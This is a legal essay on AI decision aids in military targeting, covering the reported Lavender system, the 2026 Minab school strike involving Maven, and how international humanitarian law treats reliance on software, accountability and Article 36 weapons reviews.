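When a campaign is large, even a low error rate in target records for buildings can also lead to many mistaken strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after one month. If 1 percent of the target records behind such a campaign were wrong and nobody caught the errors, about 130 strikes would hit the wrong kind of place. Nobody has published the real error rate.

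### Lavender and Where's Daddy

In the best-known account of a program that flags people, +972 reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. According to the report, those above a set rating became potential targets. An operator checked only that the person was male, and a second program, called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted staff when the person reached home.

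According to anonymous intelligence officers cited by +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew that about 10 percent of its results were errors. At that rate, roughly 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though not all of them would have been attacked.

The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Wolf uses the +972 account to illustrate where a force could take precautions, without treating it as established.

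Wolf's analysis starts with legal qualification, the decision about which class of people forces may attack. Humans probably made this decision in Gaza without software. An error at this step affects every later one. The ICRC holds that only members of an armed group with a continuous combat function may be targeted at any time, while Schmitt and Schauss include all members except medical and religious personnel. If a force takes the ICRC's view but its training data also include the group's clerks, the program will learn to identify the wrong people.

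The force then chooses a method and features for classifying individuals as targets or non-targets. Lavender reportedly relied on proxies, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Changing phones does not itself remove a person's legal protection. A proxy is lawful evidence only if it correlates strongly enough with what makes a person targetable, as an enemy uniform usually does.

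Someone must also choose the rating at which a person becomes a target. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every proxy are fighters 99 percent of the time, but only half of the fighters show them all. If there are 20,000 fighters, a rule requiring every proxy finds 10,000 of them and wrongly flags about 100 civilians. A looser rule finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides how many civilians the force is willing to misclassify, which looks very much like planning attacks in the sense of Article 57.

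The operator is supposed to catch the program's errors after it classifies people. Checking that a target is male adds a new feature, but a weak one. In the first row of the table, if a tenth of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, the check would remove 980 of them and leave 8,820. Civilians would still make up about a third of the list.

Identification and location come last, because a program that has only a name must connect it to a person at an address. A phone is an imperfect proxy for its owner, because people lend, sell and share phones. If the classification and the location are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the strike hits the intended sort of person in the intended place only 81 percent of the time. Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover this step too, since otherwise careless identification could undo a careful legal assessment. Waiting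 until the target is at home also raises the likely harm to the family, but that falls under the duty to minimise incidental harm, not the duty to verify.

If the Israeli account is accurate, Lavender supplied leads and its error rate mattered less, because analysts verified each target separately. If +972 is right, checking only the person's sex, despite a known error rate of 10 percent, falls well short of doing everything feasible to verify a target, at least when the target posed no immediate threat. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without the strike files.

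### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, some of its personnel knew within hours. The investigation was nearly complete by September, but in October senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what outsiders know about the targeting therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

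The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. That database continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site, along with other possible targets, into Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting platform, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

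Other reports add details that are not entirely consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But images from a year earlier already showed a playground, so the imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse for anyone to notice the school. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN's sources said the databases had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for "expediency". Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

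A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This differs from the stale database entry explanation, though both could be true.

The mission found that the American failure to verify went beyond negligence. It had "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* was more cautious about the facts, raising concerns that US forces had relied on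 outdated intelligence and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. American officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

The obvious defence is that commanders reasonably relied on an official record that listed the site as military. The new presumption of civilian status does not by itself defeat this defence, because a database entry is information indicating a military objective. The duty to verify is the greater obstacle. The school was a fixed building, planners chose it before the war began, and commercial satellites had photographed its walls for years. Spending 15 minutes checking a recent image of each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about one working day for thirty analysts. Surprise has military value, but the United States chose when to attack, so it was largely responsible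 for the lack of time.

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, including nine of the ten at Central Command. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have caught the error. A force that dismissed its reviewers can't easily argue that the shortage limited what was feasible, because it has a duty to set up an effective system for evaluating intelligence.

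All of this holds whether or not AI played a part. People failed to correct the outdated entry, and the Belgrade embassy bombing shows that a bad database can lead to the same kind of disaster without AI. The officials did, however, tell the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials whom O'Connor interviewed for Newsweek said that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed.

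The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether a model picked out the school or only displayed an existing entry, whether the database warnings appeared on the screens staff were using, or whether anyone looked at a recent photograph.

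If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven would catch errors, their reliance on it was unreasonable even if the software worked perfectly, because no one has shown that it was designed or tested for that task.

### Whether a better tool raises the standard

If a program could have compared the Minab record with a recent image and detected the playground, would a force that owned it have been obliged to use it?

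There is a good case that a force must use an automated tool if it has one that would better protect civilians, since the feasibility of a precaution depends on a force's means. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has argued that AI can make target selection and damage estimates more accurate and should be treated as a precaution alongside the familiar ones. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must produce more false positives than people do. By Wolf's reasoning, a force with two methods must choose the one that endangers fewer civilians unless it would lose too much military advantage, with no preference for the human method.

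Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicts that states will apply the treaty's rules on attacks in a more uniform and calculable way, though its wording will stay the same. Software needs numbers, so a force that programs these rules must first define terms such as "doubt" in figures. It might define the absence of doubt as 80 percent certainty that an object contributes to military action. Vestner expects forces to use these figures in decisions made without AI too, because one set of definitions is simpler to apply. The test would then shift from the good faith of a reasonable commander towards statistical certainty at levels set in advance.

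This is plausible as a forecast of military habits, since casualty thresholds developed in much the same way, but it is weaker as an account of what the law requires. Vestner accepts that the required level of certainty could vary with the situation and the target but sets a minimum of 50 percent. An army that attacked people at 51 percent certainty could expect nearly half of them to be civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Vestner also suggests that a precaution with less than a 20 percent chance of preventing harm might count as unfeasible if it conflicted sharply with military needs. But feasibility depends on more than the chance of success, since looking at a photograph for a minute is feasible even if it reveals an error only one time in a hundred.

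Such figures would not become customary law merely because many forces wrote them into their software, since states can disclaim them, as the United States has disclaimed its estimating method. Vestner acknowledges that states may prefer to keep the rules vague and preserve their freedom of action.

Another objection is that a duty to use better tools penalises the forces that invest in them. A rich army with satellites would face a heavier duty than a poor one with binoculars, and might prefer not to buy a tool whose output could later be used to show what it should have known. The same inequality arises with every feasible precaution. The incentive to stay ignorant is a real problem, though the duty to maintain an effective intelligence system limits it. That duty doesn't oblige every army to buy the latest product.

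A more accurate tool can also lead to more deaths. If a force goes from 100 strikes a week with 10 mistakes to 300 strikes with 15, its error rate halves, but it kills more civilians by mistake. The rules on attacks apply to each strike separately and barely address the total, so the tool could be a precaution in each strike while the campaign became more dangerous for civilians.

A claim that a tool is better needs evidence from conditions like those in which the force will use it. A manufacturer's demonstration wouldn't oblige anyone to trust the product. If a force already has a tool that its own tests show to be more reliable, and can use it without serious drawbacks, refusing to run it on a planned target would be hard to defend. The commander would have to run the check and consider the result, but wouldn't be bound by it.

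After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. If this is accurate, planners who skip the check before striking a building with an old record will find it much harder to argue that nothing more was feasible.

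## Whether a tool may decide or only advise

A commander who has a reliable tool may have to run it and consider the result, but many lawyers think the law of armed conflict forbids letting the result decide whether an attack goes ahead. On this advisory-only view, software may inform the legal judgement on an attack, but a person has to make it.

A contract dispute has made the question more pressing. The AI company Anthropic supplied the Claude language models that run inside Maven, the US military's targeting platform. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the contract allow "any lawful use" of Claude and drop terms ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, see this as a dispute over who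 sets the legal, ethical and safety limits. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits to the law, so it matters whether the law itself requires a person to decide.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the advisory-only view runs like this:

1. The duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I fall on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Whether harm is excessive is a matter for evaluation, which calculation cannot replace.
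3. Someone able to make that evaluation must answer for it.
4. So a person has to make the determination, and software may only supply material for it.

The treaty text supports the first premise well. Article 57(2)(a) requires planners to "refrain from deciding" to launch a disproportionate attack, and a treaty can't impose duties on a computer program. The ICRC argued in a 2016 paper on autonomous weapons that neither the obligations nor accountability for them can be transferred to a machine. Article 51 provides less support because it prohibits disproportionate attacks without mentioning who launches them.

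Even so, people often use devices to carry out personal duties. A driver who sets a speed limiter to 50 obeys the speed limit without watching the dial, and pays the fine if the limiter fails. Similarly, Article 57 settles who must answer for an attack, but it does not settle how far that person may rely on a machine to comply.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about evaluation. Suppose a developer collects a thousand past strikes, asks lawyers to label each one "excessive" or "not excessive", and trains a model to predict the label for a new strike. Critics object that the prediction only measures how closely the new strike resembles the old ones, whereas the law requires a judgment about the particular attack on the day it takes place. A bridge's importance, for example, may depend on a campaign plan unlike any in the data.

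This objection is weaker now that language models can read the campaign plan and write out reasons. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at an American intelligence agency, as saying that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, reply that language models are optimised for fluent text and for completing patterns, not for legal reasoning or checking facts. That is a good reason to distrust a model until someone has tested it, but it doesn't show that no model could do the job.

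A better model would not solve the problem with the training labels. Officers and academics who know the proportionality rule well give very different numbers of acceptable civilian deaths for the same target, and a model trained on one group's labels will reproduce that group's view. The people who supplied the labels did evaluate proportionality, but they did so months earlier, for a type of target, without knowing about the particular warehouse or the families next door.

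The premise is much weaker for the rule of distinction. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a question of fact, and if a program recognises tanks more reliably than a tired crew, it is hard to see what human evaluation would add. Other questions mix fact and law, such as whether a man digging beside a road at night has lost his protection as a civilian. Vestner expects AI to make more of these terms objective. That may happen, but someone must still make an evaluative choice about which figure makes a term calculable.

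Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a moral version of the argument in 2013, objecting that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not hold power over life and death. This may be a good reason for a new treaty, but it goes too far as a reading of the existing one. Compliance with the proportionality rule depends on whether the commander reaches a reasonable answer, not on what the commander feels.

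Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli legal scholars, put the moral point in more legal terms in a 2016 book chapter. They compare an army that holds power over enemy civilians to a public authority, which must exercise its discretion case by case and may not bind itself in advance. On this view, the families beside the warehouse are entitled to have somebody consider their case before the bomb falls. The idea is attractive, but it borrows from administrative law, and states have not clearly accepted that those principles govern air strikes.

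Almost any arrangement formally satisfies the third premise, since an army can always name someone as responsible. A Pentagon official told CNN that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. But the premise also requires that the person named be able to judge. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, complains that an Australian commander must answer for target recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed", cannot fully audit them, and may have ninety seconds to decide. Such a commander is formally responsible for a judgement that nobody in that position could properly make.

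### What the treaties do not require

Nobody disputes that the treaties lack an express rule. CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (May 2026) makes this point in a summary by its reporter, Lyngaas. The lawyers it quotes mostly worry about speed and predictability.

Customary law doesn't settle the question either. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argued in a 2020 article that states have not agreed on any legal requirement for human decision-making in selecting and attacking targets. A volume from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL) contains arguments both that the law requires significant human control over decisions to use force and that it doesn't.

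Defenders of the advisory-only view can answer that in 1977 only a person could "decide upon" an attack, so the drafters had no reason to say that a person must. That is fair, but drafters who never considered the question did not settle it. Some defenders also cite the Martens clause in Article 1(2) of the Protocol, which keeps civilians under the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that no treaty covers. The International Court of Justice relied on that clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but would not declare the weapons unlawful in all circumstances on that basis. The clause alone seems unlikely to prohibit delegating decisions to software.

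A subtler objection is that the rules regulate outcomes and care without specifying who must make the judgment. Suppose an officer tosses a coin to decide whether to bomb the warehouse, then bombs it, and the expected harm happens to be small and the advantage large. The strike does not breach Article 51's prohibition on disproportionate attacks, but it is still unlawful because the officer did not take constant care to spare civilians or do anything to verify the target.

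The coin example shows that the law cares about how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. But relying on a well-tested program need not be like relying on a coin. If the program had examined the target, the neighbours and the available weapons, the commander who relied on it would have taken some care, perhaps more than a hurried colleague who did it all personally. The duty of care therefore rules out blind reliance but allows a good deal of informed reliance.

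Commanders routinely delegate decisions to subordinates. A general may let a captain approve strikes below a casualty threshold, and the captain may let a sergeant choose when to fire. Each of them takes on the duties in Article 57 personally, can object to an order, and can stand trial. The law does not bind a program in this way, so a person who delegates a decision to one bears the whole duty alone.

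Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot are a more awkward precedent. Some ships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would be too slow, and few lawyers think this unlawful in itself. In 2023 seven states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The article on proportionality would require users to consider, for example, whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates. Users would therefore judge proportionality in advance, for a limited place and time.

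This refutes the strict claim that a person must judge at the moment of every shot, but it does not refute a more modest claim. On that claim, a person must either judge that the harm expected from an attack is not excessive, or set limits of place, time and target tight enough that the same judgement holds for whatever happens within them. Software may then carry out the person's judgement, but it may not replace it.

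### Where advice becomes decision

The modest claim gives different answers for tools that look similar on a screen.

An analyst who reads from a table that a bomb endangers people within 60 metres accepts the number without redoing the tests, and no one sees a legal problem in that. The table describes the effects of explosives, although its figures also reflect someone's choice of how much risk is tolerable. The table would begin to decide if a standing order allowed a strike whenever the hazard area contained no civilian building. Nobody would then ask about ammunition stored at the target, and a low estimate of civilian harm would be enough to authorise the strike.

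Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Although an army breaks no rule by not attacking the targets at the bottom of a ranked list, the ranking may hide a target of similar value that endangers fewer civilians, and Article 57(3) requires commanders to compare such targets. Staff who begin at the top also work with whatever labels the software has attached. The conference paper *Making a Combatant* (2026) argues that platforms such as Maven perform "legal work upstream" when they turn data into designations of people as combatants or civilians.

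"Combatant" is a legal conclusion, so an officer who sees that label may accept it without making the judgment himself or herself. A screen could instead show what the software has detected, such as a phone that moved with an armed unit on four of the last ten days, and leave the category blank. The officer would then have the same information but would have to draw the conclusion. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied the reported Israeli use of such systems and argue that they have moved into identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can "constrain or even exclude" meaningful human involvement. Whether this happens depends mostly on the design of the list and the time available.

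A tool meant only to advise can in effect decide, with no change to its software, if officers have too little time to review its advice. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran war, that Grok, a language model from the company xAI, generated 2,000 of them, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. If weighing one strike takes ten minutes, approving 1,000 an hour would require about 167 officers doing nothing else. With twenty officers, each would have 72 seconds per target. They would still approve each target, but for most they could only check for obvious errors.

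When a recommended strike proceeds unless someone vetoes it, a person can stop the attack but need not start it. Article 57 treats the decision to attack and the duty to cancel separately. A supervisor with a veto can perform the duty to cancel, but the only person who could have made the decision to attack is whoever switched the system on with that rule. That person had to judge strikes before the software had proposed them.

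A person can judge in advance that firing on rockets approaching a ship in open sea will be proportionate. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises Megan Ezekannagha's argument that AI can speed up fire against enemy artillery within existing law, and can even strengthen compliance by improving target validation. This is plausible for guns in empty fields, but less so for guns parked between houses, because the number of people inside changes from one salvo to the next. In a city, no officer could sensibly decide on Monday that every strike the program proposes on Tuesday will be proportionate, and giving someone a few seconds to veto each strike would not make up for this. Such a system is legally an autonomous weapon, even though a person supervises it.

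Existing products can come close to the line between advising and deciding. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, understands from Palantir representatives that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated so that once an operator approves a target, the system connects sensor to weapon. In one example, the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. This arrangement can comply with Article 57 if the operator who approved the target weighed the expected civilian harm from that particular weapon. If the operator only confirmed that the object is a tank, and the pilot assumed that someone had considered the harm to nearby civilians, neither has applied the proportionality rule.

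Suppose a program estimates deaths more accurately than any human staff. Suppose also that, over a thousand past strikes, its judgments of whether the harm was excessive matched those of an expert panel more often than the best general's did. Would the law still forbid a commander from simply following its output?

A commander with no contrary information would be acting unreasonably to replace the program's estimate of deaths with a personal guess. Whether the program is better at judging what is "excessive" depends on the panel, because a different panel would rank generals differently and the treaty does not specify which panel to use. An output of "not excessive" is also worthless if planners have skipped the precautions that Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, places before and during any proportionality assessment.

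Still, if commanders are usually wrong when they overrule the program, keeping it advisory means that civilians die so that a human can make the decision. One way to reduce this harm is to let the program veto strikes long before letting it order them. The law of armed conflict almost never obliges anyone to attack, so an army may bind itself to call off every strike the program rejects, and the proportionality rule doesn't require anyone to evaluate the decision not to attack. This may be bad tactics, and if the staff then turn to another target, they have to assess that one afresh. But if an army binds itself to launch every strike the program accepts, it attacks based on an evaluation that no person made.

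### The legal adviser under Article 82

Software might take over the work of legal advisers as well as that of commanders. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states at all times, and parties to a conflict while it lasts, to ensure that legal advisers are "available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". They advise on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol and on what instruction the troops should receive. The ICRC's study of customary law treats the core of this duty as binding on all states, including those not party to the Protocol.

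The article applies to states, so a commander who skips legal advice does not personally breach it, although this may be a failure to take feasible precautions or a breach of orders. It does not require a lawyer at every strike. The phrases "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" allow for an infantry platoon with no lawyer in reach. Commanders do not have to follow the advice, and a lawyer's approval does not make an unlawful strike lawful.

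Reports from the Iran war raised the possibility that software now does some of this work. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, wrote that Maven "can apply automated legal reasoning to assess the grounds for a strike". Rudaw names no official or document behind the claim and credits The Week, a magazine that largely condenses other outlets' journalism. The Week was probably not the origin, because the claim had already been in the press before its article appeared in late March 2026.

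The better-documented descriptions of Maven do not confirm the claim. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, lists six baseline capabilities, including target management, computer-vision detections and generative AI, but none is a legal review of strikes. The closest is a "policy library" built on a language model, which helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with foreign partners. The list is not exhaustive, and Maven lets users build their own functions on language models, so a unit could have built a legal assistant that is not listed. The reported function is plausible, but for now the report has no traceable source.

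It is also unclear what "automated legal reasoning" would mean. It might mean ordinary software that checks that the file is complete, that the building is not on the no-strike list and that an officer of the right rank has signed. It might mean a language model that drafts a legal memorandum for a lawyer to correct, or a system that displays "lawful" beside a button for approving the strike. These have little in common legally, and public debate would be better informed if people knew which one, if any, the Pentagon uses.

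On the better reading of Article 82, a state that replaced its legal advisers with software would breach the article, but it could give its advisers software to use. In ordinary usage a legal adviser is a person, and so is a *conseiller juridique* in the French text. A state might reply that the article exists to give commanders sound advice and doesn't specify qualifications, so a program that advises better than a junior lawyer serves the purpose. This argument has some force for a platoon that would otherwise have no adviser. But an adviser's job includes more than answering questions. A lawyer on the staff can notice that nobody has asked about the displaced families, refuse to endorse a strike, and take the matter to a more senior lawyer. A program can raise prepared warnings, and a capable one may raise unexpected ones, but no one would be embarrassed at a hearing because it failed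 to raise one.

There is plenty that such software may do for a lawyer:

- flag imagery older than a set number of days, or a damage estimate made for a different hour
- find the rules of engagement that apply, and earlier approvals for similar targets
- point out facts in the file that contradict each other
- list the questions that the file doesn't answer

The last of these is probably the most useful. A hurried lawyer can simply agree with a draft that begins "the strike is lawful because", but a list of unanswered questions shows the lawyer what still needs checking. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that the need for legal experts will only grow, from the purchase of a weapon to its firing. If software multiplies the number of targets and the number of lawyers stays the same, lawyers will have less time to review each target, even if every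 tool is helpful.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the software forecasts two deaths at the warehouse, the commander relies on it, and sixty people die. Three bodies of law then govern who is responsible, each covering different people.

States are responsible under customary law, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in draft articles in 2001, and, in armed conflict, under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I. A state answers for everything that members of its armed forces do. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its troops' conduct in the Congo, whether or not they had disobeyed instructions. The same reasoning covers a soldier who trusted a bad program, even if a private company wrote it.

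A state's responsibility does not generally depend on intent, but the state must have broken a rule. If the commander's reliance was reasonable and everyone else did what was feasible, the state has not breached the proportionality rule or the duty to take precautions, and it is not responsible, however many people died. In 2004, the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body set up by the two countries, ruled on a case in which Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia dropped cluster bombs around a school. The Commission was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately aimed at civilians, but held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

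State responsibility is also best suited to cases where knowledge is divided among many people. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former American target analyst says that internal rules required developed targets to be reviewed every three to five years, that analysts repeatedly warned their superiors about overdue records, and that the leadership considered the level of upkeep acceptable. If this is accurate, the commander who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have known nothing about the warnings. But the analysts and the commander belong to the same state, and a state that fails to pass a warning from one office to another can hardly claim that it did everything feasible.

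Criminal liability is far harder to establish. Under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it "in the knowledge" that the harm would be clearly excessive. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2014 case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges interpreted this standard as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the required mental element.

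A commander who believed the forecast of two deaths did not know that sixty people would die, so is not guilty of this crime. This is true even if the belief was foolish, because the article requires knowledge and carelessness is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, held in the Galić case that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National law may also set a lower standard than the Rome Statute.

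The harder case is when the software forecasts the harm correctly but evaluates it wrongly. Suppose it predicts that a strike on a shed of rifle ammunition will cause sixty deaths but marks the strike "not excessive", and the commander accepts that evaluation. The commander knew all the facts, and a mistake about the law is normally no defence. But a footnote in the Elements of Crimes, a document that guides the court's judges, requires the perpetrator of this crime to personally "make the value judgement" that the harm is clearly excessive. Read literally, the footnote means that a commander who left the evaluation to the program never made that judgement and could not be guilty.

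That would perversely reward delegation, and the footnote doesn't compel it. It also requires a court to evaluate the value judgement on the information the perpetrator had at the time. Judges could infer from sixty expected deaths and a few crates of ammunition that the commander must have seen the imbalance, whatever the screen showed. This inference is strong when the imbalance is extreme but weakens as the imbalance shrinks. No court has had to decide the point.

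Command responsibility is the remaining route to liability. In everyday military speech, and in the Cove article, it means that a commander answers for everything the unit does. The legal doctrine is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is guilty if forces under the commander's effective control commit crimes, and the commander knew or "should have known" about them but failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the officer who relied on it honestly believed its forecast, that officer has probably committed no crime either, in which case the superior would not be liable under Article 28.

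| How the commander relied on a forecast that was far too low | The state | The commander, before the International Criminal Court | That commander's superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably | No breach, unless another office failed in its own duties | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Carelessly but honestly | Responsible for the failure to take precautions | Not guilty of launching a clearly excessive attack | Probably not guilty, because no subordinate committed a crime |
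| Knowing that the true harm would be clearly excessive | Responsible | Guilty | Guilty if the superior knew or should have known and failed to act |

The doctrine could apply to a general who reads report after report showing that officers approve strikes they know will cause clearly excessive harm because the software has marked them acceptable. The general has to intervene, but how much the general must do is uncertain. In 2018 the court's appeal judges, by three votes to two, acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and that judges should not use hindsight to list what the commander could have done. On that reasoning, a prosecutor could not simply argue that the general should have switched the program off.

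Woodcock and Dorsey apply the phrase "knew, or should have known" to the Minab strike and conclude that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known of the risk. That standard is a good test of whether the strike was lawful. But showing that a commander should have known is not enough to convict him of launching a clearly excessive attack under the Rome Statute, where "should have known" appears only in the rules on superiors. In public arguments about AI and accountability, people often confuse the test for lawfulness with the test for criminal guilt, and then treat the absence of a conviction as proof that the strike was legal.

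Software developers are even harder to hold criminally liable. A developer who assists a crime is liable under Article 25 of the Rome Statute only if the assistance was given for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a supplier of a general targeting platform will nearly always be able to deny having that purpose.

An officer who carelessly trusts a human informant also escapes conviction if the belief was honest, so the gap in criminal responsibility for factual errors is no special reason to keep software from making factual findings. The gap in responsibility for evaluation is different because it arises only when no person has weighed the harm. A commander who writes down, before the strike, why sixty deaths are acceptable for the target has made the value judgement that the crime requires and has left a record that a court can examine.

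## Whether decision aids need a legal review like weapons

A commander who starts to doubt a program mid-campaign has little time to test it, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a check much earlier, often in peacetime. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". During the negotiations, some governments proposed an international body to do this, but too few supported it, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own arsenal, usually in secret. Reviewers can approve a weapon for only some uses and give commanders a list of conditions.

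### Who has to carry out reviews

Article 36 binds every state that has joined the Protocol, but few of them seem to comply. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The only states outside the Protocol that Buchan names are the United States and Israel. The United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory.

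Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the duty arguably binds all states as custom. That is hard to establish because there is so little state practice. Buchan makes a better argument from Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Both the United States and Israel are parties. A state can hardly ensure that its forces obey the law if nobody has examined the effects of their equipment. The duty under Article 1 is narrower than the one under Article 36, because it requires a review only before forces use the equipment, and only against the law of armed conflict.

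### Narrow, broad and functional readings

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Klonowska (2022), writing on the ICRC's law blog, explains that the drafters left the terms open so that states could not escape the rule by inventing new kinds of tool.

On the narrow reading, only things that cause harm need a review. Lawyers long took "means" to refer to a weapon's design and "methods" to its expected use, so software was reviewed only as part of a weapon. Buchan counts all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon, including the software that predicts whether a rocket will hit a populated area, because an unbroken chain leads from detection to interception. If an officer read the same prediction on a screen and then chose what to do, the software would not need a review on the narrow reading, although its errors could lead to as many deaths.

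The broad reading covers anything that shapes how a force fights. Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British forces, defined means of warfare in 2003 as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Buchan applies this definition to Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel, an Israeli program that finds buildings to attack, and concludes that all three are means of warfare even though people make the final decisions. The ICRC similarly regards decision aids that influence how forces use weapons as "methods" of warfare, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025).

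The narrow reading makes the word "means" nearly redundant. The broad reading has no obvious limit, since radios and weather forecasts also affect a force's offensive capability. Buchan excludes terrain-mapping and navigation software, but McClelland's definition gives no basis for this, because an air force needs navigation to attack.

Klonowska's proposal sorts tools by what they do. It comes down to four questions:

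1. Could the intended use of the tool break international law?
2. Is the tool an integral part of critical decisions, such as targeting?
3. Does it interpret or filter information, and not merely display it?
4. Does the force intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

A drone's video feed does not meet the test in question 3, but software that recognises targets in the video does. Question 1 excludes very little because almost any tool can contribute to a violation, so the result depends mostly on the other three questions.

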